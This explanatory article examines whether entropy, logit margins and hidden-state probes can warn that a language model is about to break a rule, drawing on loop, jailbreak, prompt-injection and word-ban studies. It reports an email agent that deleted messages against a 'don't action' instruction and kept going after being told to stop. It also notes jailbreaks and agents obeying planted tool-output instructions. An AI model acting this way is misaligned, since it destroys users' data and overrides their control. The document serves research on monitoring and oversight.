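# Can token-level uncertainty signals warn of an impending policy violation?

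## Entropy, logits, probes and what counts as a warning

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record those scores and the intermediate numbers behind them. Token-level uncertainty signals summarize these numbers. The most familiar is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions for the next token. Researchers often use such signals to look for invented facts. The signals might also warn that a model is about to break a rule, if they shift early enough for someone to stop it.

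A policy violation is an output or action that breaks a rule the model's developer trained it to follow, or a rule that someone wrote into its instructions. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse help with fraud commits a violation if it writes a lottery-scam letter that would work on a real victim for a user who says the letter is research for a novel. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, can also commit violations. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email account in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

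The rule about waiting appears to have dropped out when the software squeezed a large inbox into the model's working memory. If so, this was an unwitting violation, meaning that the model lacked the facts it needed to see that a rule applied. A breach is a violation by a model that did have the information needed to comply. The difference matters for monitoring, because a model that has lost the rule has no reason to show any sign of conflict over it. (Asked later, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but an answer after the fact is weak evidence about what the model had in front of it at the time.)

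### From scores to a token

The raw score for a candidate token is its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, in the form that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. The exponential makes all the scores positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

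A toy vocabulary has two entries, "refuse" with a logit of 2.2 and "comply" with a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, exp(2.2) is about 9 and exp(0) is 1, so the model refuses with a probability of about 0.9 and complies with a probability of about 0.1. No monitor can determine before the draw which token will be sampled, so a warning can only indicate that the probability of complying has become too high.

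The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability: −0.105 for "refuse" and −2.303 for "comply". The further below zero, the more surprising the token. Token entropy is the average surprise over all the candidates, each weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the sum in the example is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 1, and an even split between two options gives 0.693, the maximum for two options. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the position in the text, not of the token sampled there. It also depends on the temperature, T. Halving T in the example changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1 and cuts the entropy to 0.066 with the logits unchanged, so entropies are comparable only at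 the same temperature.

Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B generated while working through competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth exceeded 0.672. The low values occurred on word endings, scraps of code and pieces of formulas, which the preceding text almost determines. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning could branch, had high values. Entropy spikes are therefore a normal part of competent work, and a monitor that treated each one as a warning would raise constant false alarms.

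A long answer yields thousands of entropy values, which a monitor has to summarize. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses the mean, the maximum, the standard deviation and a count of spikes. The choice of statistic matters because the mean can hide a brief spike. If entropy jumps by one nat at a single token, the mean over a thousand tokens rises by only 0.001 nats.

### Which way the model leans

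If the two probabilities are swapped, so that "refuse" has 0.1 and "comply" has 0.9, the entropy is still 0.325 nats, because the formula adds the same two terms in a different order. The model has gone from probably refusing to probably complying, but entropy measures only how uncertain the model is, not which option is more likely. The log-odds do change with the swap. They are the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by that of complying, and they go from log(0.9/0.1), or +2.2, to −2.2.

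Entropy can also change when the chance of compliance does not, because much of it reflects uncertainty about phrasing. Suppose the model has three wordings for a refusal, "Sorry", "I can't" and "Unfortunately", each at 0.3, with "comply" still at 0.1. The entropy is now 1.31 nats, four times what it was, although the chance of compliance is the same.

A logit margin avoids both problems by fixing in advance which options matter. It is the difference in score between two sets of tokens, such as those that open a refusal and those that open compliance. With one token in each set, the margin equals the log-odds exactly at a temperature of 1, because the softmax denominator cancels. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over word lists and subtracts refusal from compliance, so a positive margin means that the model is leaning towards compliance. The toy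 example uses the opposite sign. To use a margin, someone has to know the relevant words, which is fairly easy for a chatbot that might say "Sorry" or "Sure", but it is less obvious what the two lists would contain for an agent about to delete an inbox.

### Hidden states and probes

Logits come out at the end of a long computation. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or activation. These vectors hold much that never shows in the next word, and a probe is a way of reading them. It is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that takes a hidden state and returns a score between 0 and 1. A linear probe has the simplest useful form:

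s = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are the weights and offset that training adjusts, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the hidden state is (1.5, 0.5), the weights are (2, −1) and the offset is −1, the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same, and it takes little extra compute because the model already computes the hidden state.

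Entropy has a fixed meaning, but what a probe measures depends on its training labels. A probe trained on tokens that precede violations scores how closely new text resembles the run-up to the violations in its training set. That can be exactly what a monitor needs, but the score can also reflect anything that correlated with those violations, such as topic or text length, and nothing in the probe's formula prevents this.

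### Who can read the numbers

A probe needs the model's internals, so in practice only a developer, or someone running a model with published weights, can use one. An outsider can estimate entropy and margins from log-probabilities, but most providers don't return any. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. Access to log-probabilities from the leading closed models has been shrinking. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20, that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5 and only in some configurations, that Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude has never offered it.

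A short list of token log-probabilities only partly determines entropy. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) explains that a properly normalised list reveals the total probability of the hidden tokens, but not how it is divided among them. Suppose five tokens are visible, one with probability 0.75 and the other four with 0.05 each, which leaves 0.05 hidden. If one hidden token has all of that probability, the entropy is 0.96 nats. If it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, the entropy is 1.54 nats.

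Margins fail more abruptly, because a token that is missing from the list has no score to subtract. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) computes log P(yes) − log P(no) from the first token of answers by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and excludes five cases in which one of the two words was not in the list. Missing tokens are a much bigger problem for margins that use sets of words instead of a single yes and no. When Park and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B's output down to the top 20 tokens, only 2 to 3% of their refusal tokens remained, and the sign of the resulting margin matched the true one only slightly more than half the time.

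Log-probabilities are also noisy. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log-probabilities varied between identical requests, partly because a provider processes many users' requests together. A threshold on log-probabilities needs some margin for this variation.

### Hesitation or fluency

Two rival hypotheses make opposite predictions about entropy just before a model breaks a rule. The first is that entropy rises, because training has made refusal the usual response and a model departing from it spreads probability over more possible next tokens. The second is that entropy is low, because the role-play or the task has made the forbidden continuation highly probable.

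The usual measure for deciding between these hypotheses is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen run with a violation scores higher than a randomly chosen clean run. If two violating runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the violating run scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. With entropy as the score, the hesitation hypothesis predicts a value well above 0.5. A null result would be a value near 0.5, with the entropies of violating and clean runs largely overlapping. An inverted result would be clearly below 0.5, with lower entropy in violating runs, as the fluency hypothesis predicts. An inverted signal is still usable if it stays inverted, but if the direction changes from model to model, someone has to establish it for each model beforehand. A null result is most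 informative when another signal, such as a probe, succeeds on the same runs, because that shows there was something to detect.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report evidence for hesitation in *Safety Instincts*. They tested four small open models on 1,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past safety training. Harmful answers had a higher mean entropy than refusals in all four models, by between 0.37 and 0.68; for Llama-3.1-8B the means were 1.16 and 0.48. They conclude that models in some sense "know" when to refuse. But the difference could also arise because refusals are formulaic, and formulaic text has low entropy, while a harmful answer is free prose on a particular subject. The averages also cover whole responses, and the model writes most of a harmful response after the harm has begun.

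Confident refusals can also reverse the relationship between entropy and harm. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares harmful prompts with ordinary instructions and finds lower entropy on the harmful ones, because the models often refuse those confidently. High entropy is a sign of harm when harmful answers are compared with refusals, so any claim about entropy and safety should include what was compared.

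Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, come closest to arguing that fluency, in the sense of low entropy, is a warning sign. They sorted the reasoning of models that think before answering into harmful, safe, neutral and self-questioning segments, and measured entropy just before each. Entropy was lowest, at 1.30, before self-questioning segments, and they interpret such dips as points where the model commits to a decision. Their defence inserts a safety reminder whenever entropy falls below a threshold. On one benchmark it raised the share of safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 7B from 45% to 90.5%, a large gain, but one that reflects the reminder and its timing together. The entropy measurements hardly favour low entropy as a sign of danger. Entropy was almost the same before harmful segments (1.45) as before safe ones (1.48), and the self-questioning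 that followed the deepest dips occurred mostly in responses that turned out safe. Kim and colleagues themselves say that a dip is not a sign of unsafeness.

A model's predictions also spread out when its task is hard or ambiguous, a state called effort here, even though the model may be following every rule. A rise in entropy before violations is therefore weak evidence for the hesitation hypothesis until someone compares it with the rise on equally hard tasks where the model complied.

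### When an alarm counts as a warning

A signal that separates good runs from bad ones may still come too late to serve as a warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset as the first token of a failure. For an agent, the first step of the failure may be a more natural choice. An alarm is an early warning if it comes before the onset, and detection if it comes at or after it. A monitor may also judge the finished text, which is the latest form of detection.

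In Yue's case, the onset would be the first deletion command. An alarm while the agent was still planning would have saved every message, and one after the tenth deletion would have saved those that remained. A verdict on the finished log would only have helped her find the deleted messages in the trash folder. The onset is harder to place for the scam letter. It could be the "Sure" that opens the reply or the first sentence of the letter itself. Choosing the later point makes every alarm look earlier, so a claim of early warning depends on the rule for marking the onset.

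Warnings can also be false. The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free runs on which the monitor raises an alarm. Because it is counted per run, even rare token-level errors add up. A monitor that wrongly flags one token in a thousand has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a clean thousand-token answer, if the errors are independent. When violations are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones. If one run in a hundred contains a violation, a monitor that catches 80% of violations at a false-alarm rate of 5% will be wrong in about six alarms out of seven.

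AUROC involves no threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a working monitor would raise. When each run gets a single score, it also ignores where in the run the signal appeared. The same problem occurs in medicine. De Negri and colleagues, who built a protocol that scores alarms against the onset, cite an evaluation by Kamran and others of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital system that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 on those made before clinicians had begun to test or treat for it. The system seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

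## Repetition loops: a test that separates warning from detection

A language model in a repetition loop repeats the same phrase or passage until it reaches its length limit. This is a failure but not a policy violation, because no rule forbids it, and the damage is usually a useless answer and some wasted computing. Loops make a useful test because people can mark exactly where one begins, which is much harder in a case like the scam letter.

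De Negri and colleagues tried out their protocol, PREWARN ("pre-onset warning evaluation"), on loops to see whether monitors with excellent AUROCs also give early warnings. Some trained probes did, on two of the three models tested. Entropy had a nearly perfect AUROC on one of those models, but its alarm almost always came too late.

### How the protocol works

PREWARN applies to any monitor that gives each token a score between 0 and 1 and raises its alarm at the first token whose score reaches a threshold. The threshold comes first. The researchers set it on validation data, which plays no part in the final test, using healthy responses, meaning those without the failure. They choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a fixed share of healthy responses raise an alarm. This share is the false-alarm budget, and it was 5% in the main experiments. (For harmful text, where a miss can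 cost more than a false alarm, someone could fix the miss rate instead.)

One token is enough to trigger an alarm, so the threshold depends only on the highest score in each response. With 1,000 healthy responses and a 5% budget, the threshold is just above the 51st highest of the 1,000 maximum scores, and at most 50 responses raise an alarm.

The researchers then run the monitor on the test responses with the same threshold and compare each first alarm with the onset. The early-warning rate is the share of first alarms on failing responses that come before the onset. If a monitor fires on 8 of 10 loops, and on 6 of those before the onset, its rate is 6/8, or 75%. The two missed loops don't count, so a monitor that fired on only one loop, before the onset, would score 100%. The early-warning rate means little without the detection rate, which is 8/10 here.

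Some early alarms are due to chance, since a monitor that fires at random will sometimes fire before an onset. De Negri and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if every token had a fixed probability of about one in 10,000 of setting off an alarm, chosen to use up the same 5% budget.

### The responses and their onsets

The three models were Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all open and tuned to follow instructions. Each model gave 10 answers to each of 3,630 prompts, which covered mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. The temperature was 0.7, and each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens. The loops arose without prompts designed to cause them.

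A response counted as a loop only if it was still repeating itself at the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses that reached the limit and marked the onset of each loop by quoting the first occurrence of the repeated passage, not the first repeat. The onset therefore comes before any repetition is visible in the text. The judge also saw the prompt, because some repetition is legitimate. For example, a brute-force search may write the same line hundreds of times with a different number each time.

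Four human reviewers then checked the judge's 1,024 verdicts on test responses, with one reviewer per response. They upheld 97 to 99% of the loop verdicts, depending on the model. They kept the judge's onset in 92% of the confirmed loops for Llama, 87% for Mistral and 74% for Apertus. On ten Apertus responses, the judge had placed the onset between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late, so an alarm from deep inside the loop would have been counted as an early warning. The results below use the reviewers' onsets.

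### What entropy and the probes achieved

The entropy monitor averages the model's entropy over a window of recent tokens and inverts it:

s = 1 / (1 + H̄)

Here H̄ is the average entropy in nats. A very confident stretch of text scores close to 1, and an uncertain one scores lower.

The main probe is linear and reads the hidden state at a single layer. De Negri and colleagues call it frozen because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. To train it, they labelled every token as positive starting 256 tokens before the loop's onset, so the probe learned to fire before the loop. They trained a probe at nearly every layer and used validation data to pick the best, which was layer 15 of 32 for Apertus and Llama and layer 5 for Mistral.

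| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test responses that loop | 3.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Entropy: AUROC | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| Entropy: first alarm before onset | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Random alarms: first alarm before onset | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Frozen probe: AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Frozen probe: first alarm before onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Frozen probe: median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

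On Apertus, entropy separated looping from healthy responses almost perfectly, but only 11% of its first alarms came before the loop began, compared with 25% of random alarms. This comparison makes entropy look a little worse than it is, because random alarms went off on only 32% of the loops, while entropy alarms went off on all of them. As a share of all loops, entropy alarms came before the onset in 11% and random alarms in about 8%. Neither is much use as a warning, but entropy is a good detector, since it flagged 79% of the tokens inside the loops.

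The frozen probe did far better on Apertus and Llama, where it warned of most loops. An alarm 172 tokens ahead leaves time to stop the model or restart the answer. On Mistral, the probe found 99% of the loops, but usually late. It flagged no larger a share of tokens just before the onset than earlier in the response, so Mistral's hidden states may hold little sign of a loop until it starts.

De Negri and colleagues also trained adapted probes, which add small trainable adjustments to the layers below the probe and need a second pass through those layers. These flagged more than twice as many of the 256 tokens before the onset as probes without the adjustments did at the same layers. But the early-warning rate barely rose, to 70% on Apertus, 66% on Llama and 31% on Mistral, because most of the extra flags were in responses that already had an early alarm.

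Duan, Pang and colleagues had already had some success with hidden states in reasoning models. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence, gave the sentence a score xᵢ with a linear classifier, and added up the scores as the text went on:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The constant r is the average score of normal text, so the sum grows only if the scores stay unusually high. An alarm goes off when the sum stays above a limit for several sentences. Across eight models, this method caught 64 to 76% of loops before the model began repeating itself word for word, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal responses. Those lead times aren't comparable with De Negri's, because Duan and colleagues define onset as the start of word-for-word repetition. They found that models often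 restate the same idea in different words before that point, and an alarm in that phase counts as early only under this definition.

### Why entropy falls, and why it falls too late

In this experiment, low entropy is the sign of trouble, because models write loops with high confidence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning to Break the Loop* that the more often a sentence has already appeared in the text, the more likely the model is to write it again. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) demonstrates this with an input that repeats one sentence about a peaceful cemetery. The probabilities of the sentence's words quickly rise to nearly 1.

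A little bad training data may be enough to cause this. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained a small model to navigate a graph, where looping meant repeatedly returning to the start. When the training data contained no examples of endless looping, the probability of another return stayed roughly constant. When one example in a thousand showed endless looping, the model began a run in much the same way, but after a few loops that probability rose towards 1.

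Pipis and colleagues found that when real reasoning models start to loop, their predictions look fairly normal, and their confidence builds up with the repeats. Low entropy therefore results from looping rather than preceding it, so a monitor that waits for low entropy will nearly always be too late to give early warning.

The averaging window delays the alarm further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entropy averages 0.5 nats in normal text and 0.02 in a loop, and that the threshold on s is 0.85, so the monitor fires when H̄ drops below 0.176. With a 512-token window, the loop has to fill about two thirds of the window before the monitor fires, which takes about 345 tokens even if entropy drops at once. On Apertus, the real entropy monitor's median first alarm came 536 tokens after the onset.

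A shorter window would react faster, but healthy text is full of short confident stretches, such as formulas and code. The threshold has to be set above all of these to stay within the budget, so almost nothing reaches it. With a 64-token window and a 1% budget, the entropy monitor flagged less than 2% of the tokens inside Apertus's loops.

In reasoning models, entropy may rise before the loop begins. Duan and colleagues found that words such as "But" and "Wait", at which entropy is typically high, were unusually dense just before the repetition. They think the model has reached an impasse and keeps retrying. If entropy does rise first, a monitor tuned to its later collapse would miss the earlier warning. However, Duan and colleagues counted words from a list and did not test entropy itself as an alarm.

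### Almost perfect scores from length alone

One of De Negri's baselines ignores the text. It scores the last token of any response that reaches the 4,096-token limit as 1 and every other token as 0. Its AUROC was at least 0.999 on all three models, higher than the frozen probe's on Llama and Mistral. But it never gave an early warning, and on Apertus its median alarm came 3,276 tokens into the loop.

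This follows from how the researchers defined the failure. They counted a loop only if it ran to the limit, and they labeled a response healthy if it looped but then stopped by itself. The reviewers checked 1,024 test responses that reached the limit, and 1,001 were loops. Knowing that a response reached the limit is therefore almost the same as knowing its label.

Length also inflates the AUROC of monitors that don't use it deliberately. A response is usually scored by its highest token score, and a longer response has more chances to produce a high one. If the token scores are random noise, the highest score across two responses is equally likely to fall on any token. A response with n₁ tokens therefore scores higher than one with n₂ tokens with probability n₁ / (n₁ + n₂). For a loop of 4,096 tokens and a healthy answer of 500, that is 0.89. The random alarms in the experiment had AUROCs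 between 0.88 and 0.90, high enough that many readers would think the monitor was good.

De Negri and colleagues showed directly how little AUROC reveals about timing. They took the token scores of three Apertus probes and shuffled them within each response. In a second version they kept only the highest score of each response and erased the rest. Neither change affects the maximum, so the AUROC stayed the same. The early-warning rate was 95 to 96% after shuffling and 1 to 2% with only the maximum left. (Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, since it moves scores from the loop to the start of the response.)

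The probes' early warnings may also partly reflect response length. On Apertus and Llama, a loop typically starts after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could be detecting unusual length. All the probes did flag more tokens in healthy responses as these got longer. Task difficulty may also contribute, since most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped more on harder problems. Some evidence from Apertus suggests that length is not the whole explanation, because the adapted probes flagged looping responses well before the onset more often than they flagged healthy ones at any of the first 2,048 positions. On Llama, the flag rate for long healthy responses reached that of looping ones.

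De Negri's baselines don't include a simple one that would help to settle this, which is to raise an alarm once a response grows longer than 95% of healthy ones. Unlike the rule that waits for the limit, this baseline could raise an alarm before the onset. The probes' advantage over it would be the part of the warning that length doesn't explain.

### New kinds of prompts

The frozen probes gave early warnings less often on prompts from two sources that were not in their training data, competitive programming and medical reasoning. The early-warning rate fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The probes still raised an alarm on at least 96% of the loops, but the median alarm now came after the onset on all three models. The Apertus figure is based on only 24 loops.

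Some of this drop may come from the threshold rather than a weaker signal. On the new prompts, the frozen probes raised false alarms on about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the 5% budget, so the threshold was much stricter than intended. When De Negri and colleagues cut the budget to 1% on the familiar prompts, the early-warning rates were 43%, 18% and 8%, close to the rates on the new prompts. Recalibrating on healthy responses from the new sources might recover some of the lost warnings.

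The adapted probes performed better on average, but unevenly. On Apertus, they warned of all or nearly all of the 24 loops. On Llama, the adapted probe at its own best layer warned of 95% of the programming loops but only 2% of the medical ones. An operator who had tested it only on programming would have missed the failure on medicine.

### The same problem in a hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model has a longer record outside the laboratory, and its score recognised sepsis far better than it predicted it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The model updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, and the study used the highest value as the score for the stay, much as De Negri's AUROC uses the highest token score. The AUROC was 0.87 with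 scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 with only scores from before clinicians had ordered tests or treatment. Across the same three periods, the share of alerts that were right fell from 16% to 8% and then to 5%.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The Epic model's inputs include antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. This is only part of the explanation, because there is also less data on a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

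Other hospitals had the same timing problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two county emergency departments in 2023, where the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates Epic's second version and reports an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 with clinicians' first orders as the deadline. For the cases this version catches, the median lead is between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital. Early warning of sepsis is therefore possible, though the first version's AUROC of 0.87 was not evidence that it could be done.

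### From a good score to a usable alarm

AUROC can also mislead when the signal is measured before the violation. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing a planted malicious instruction. Obeying that instruction is closer to a policy violation than a repetition loop is. The probes used the hidden states of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it received the planted text and before its next action to predict whether it would go on to obey. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

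A toy example shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose 6 of 100 clean runs score between 0.90 and 0.99, the other 94 score 0.1, and every unsafe run scores 0.8. An unsafe run scores higher than a clean one in 94 of 100 pairings, so the AUROC is 0.94. But a 5% budget allows only five alarms on the clean runs, so the threshold must be above 0.90, and the monitor misses every unsafe run. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an operator with a tight budget can use only the strictest ones, where a few high-scoring clean runs can determine how many unsafe runs the monitor catches.

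The false-alarm budget may not hold on new data. Gao set another probe's threshold to allow at most 10% false alarms, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. False alarms also add up over repeated attempts, just as they do over tokens. If each of ten clean attempts has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. Gao therefore counted false alarms per case, over ten attempts, which is stricter than counting them per attempt.

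There may not even be enough data to set a threshold. Being 95% confident that false alarms stay under 5% takes at least 59 independent clean cases, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ falls below 0.05. Gao had only 23 in a test on web agents, too few to justify any threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

These results come from small tests with a single 7B model and don't show that probes always fail at tight budgets. Gao's monitor combined hidden states with text features to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. Its AUROC was 0.935, hardly higher than the 0.92 on AgentDojo, and it caught 72% of the refusals at the 5% budget.

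A monitor that keeps to its budget still faces the problem of rare failures. Take 10,000 responses, of which 1% fail, and a monitor that warns of 65% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is about what the frozen probe managed on Apertus. It warns of 65 of the 100 failures. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the 9,900 healthy responses, which is 495. Of these 560 alarms, about 12% are right. (The probe would also fire on most of the other 35 failures, but only after they had begun.)

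In general, if π is the share of responses that fail, d the share of failures the monitor warns of and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 3.2% of responses looped, as in the Apertus test, about 30% of the same monitor's warnings would be right. When 1% of responses loop, lowering the false-alarm limit to 1% also makes about 30% of warnings right. In 10,000 responses, the Apertus probe would then warn of only about 42 loops, but it would raise 99 false alarms instead of 495. At the false-alarm rates that Duan and colleagues report, only 2 to 3% of warnings would be right.

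Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software discards the answer and starts again, 495 unnecessary restarts in 10,000 responses waste little computation, and avoiding a loop on Apertus typically saves more than 3,000 tokens. If a person reviews every alarm, they will see between seven and eight false alarms for each real one, and may well stop taking them seriously.

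## Forbidden words: breaking a simple rule with confidence

Models can be as confident when they break a rule as they are in a repetition loop. A ban on a single word is about the simplest rule a model can break, and a text search shows whether it did. The model also has both the rule and the word in its context, so every violation breaks a rule it was given. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested such bans on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model broke them most often on the questions where it was most confident of the answer without the ban.

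### The pull of the obvious answer

Rana's 2,500 prompts each have one obvious one-word answer. Some are idioms with the last word missing, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___". Others ask for facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold, or for everyday knowledge. A language model wrote others, which are more fanciful. Each prompt has two versions. The first only asks for a one-word answer, and the second adds an instruction that names the obvious word and forbids it.

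Rana defines semantic pressure, P₀, as the probability that the model gives the obvious word when there is no ban:

P₀ = Σₛ P(s | prompt without the ban)

Here s runs over the ways of writing the word, such as "bush", "Bush" and "BUSH". P₁ is the same sum with the ban in place, and the difference P₀ − P₁ measures suppression. If the ban cuts the probability of "bush" from 0.95 to 0.15, suppression is 0.80.

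Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in all, at a temperature of 1. About 23% contained the forbidden word. A logistic curve relates the chance of a violation to the pressure:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

At P₀ = 0, this is σ(−2.95), or about 5%. At P₀ = 0.5 it is σ(−1.57), or 17%, and at P₀ = 1 it is σ(−0.19), or 45%. The curve would reach 50% only at P₀ = 1.07, which is impossible because P₀ can't exceed 1. So even when the model would otherwise be certain to use the word, the fit predicts that the ban will work slightly more often than not.

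The table compares the fit with the violation rates Rana observed. The last column is the entropy of a two-way split between the forbidden word and everything else.

| P₀ without the ban | Prompts | Observed violations | Fit at midpoint | Entropy at midpoint (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% | 0.325 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% | 0.611 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% | 0.693 |
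| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% | 0.611 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% | 0.325 |

The curve smooths over a jump in the observed rate, which barely changes between the third and fourth rows, then doubles in the last. The curve also predicts single answers poorly. Its pseudo-R² is 0.165, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is perfect. Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict individual answers to a prompt with a 45% violation rate, but Rana also notes that prompts with similar pressure vary widely.

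According to the table, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever P₀ was at least 0.8 would catch about 70% of the violations and also flag 26% of the compliant answers. Its AUROC would be roughly 0.76. It would give its warning before the first token of the answer.

A warning based on P₀ would also be roundabout, because computing P₀ means running the prompt a second time without the ban and knowing which word to look for. Anyone who knows the word can instead read P₁, which is close to the chance of a violation, or block the word. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) blocked words in the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Gemma-3-4B, another small open model, kept to the rules in 91.2% of descriptions when the prompt listed the forbidden words, and in 98.5% when the software set the scores of the matching tokens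 to minus infinity. Uncertainty signals would be more useful for rules that no one can reduce to a list of words.

### Sure of the word, before the ban

The violation rate is highest on prompts where the unconstrained model is most certain of the forbidden word, whereas uncertainty about whether it will use the word is highest at a P₀ of 0.5. Prompts at 0.1 and 0.9 have the same two-way entropy, but the observed violation rates in their rows are 5% and 44%.

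Entropy over the whole vocabulary might do better if low entropy were treated as the warning. If the forbidden word has a probability of 0.95 and 100 other words share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.43 nats, assuming each word is one token. If the forbidden word has a probability of 0.05 and the other 100 share the rest equally, the entropy is 4.57 nats. But entropy would also be low if the model were nearly certain of some other word, and the risk would then be low too.

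All of these entropy values were computed without the ban, so they measure how strongly a prompt elicits the forbidden word. A monitor running alongside the model would receive different probabilities, because those would be computed with the ban in place.

### What the ban does inside the model

For prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model complied and by only 0.19 when it failed. Here Rana looked at the model's most probable answer to each prompt, which broke the ban for 624 of the 2,500 prompts.

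Part of this gap exists by definition, as Rana acknowledges. A model whose probability for "bush" falls from 0.95 to 0.05 will answer with something else, and one whose probability falls only to 0.75 will say "bush", so sorting prompts by outcome also sorts them by how much the ban suppressed the word. The size of the gap still shows that the ban tended to work almost completely or hardly at all. If most prompts had been close calls, both averages would have been nearer the middle.

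In 27% of failures, the forbidden word was more probable with the ban than without it, perhaps because the instruction itself mentions the word. The same happened in 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining third of failures, the ban made little difference.

The first version of the paper attributed 87.5% of violations to this kind of priming because the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, went more to the forbidden word than to the "do not" before it. The corrected version also checks responses that comply with the rule. The pattern appears in 90% of violations and 93% of compliant responses, so it does not work as a warning sign.

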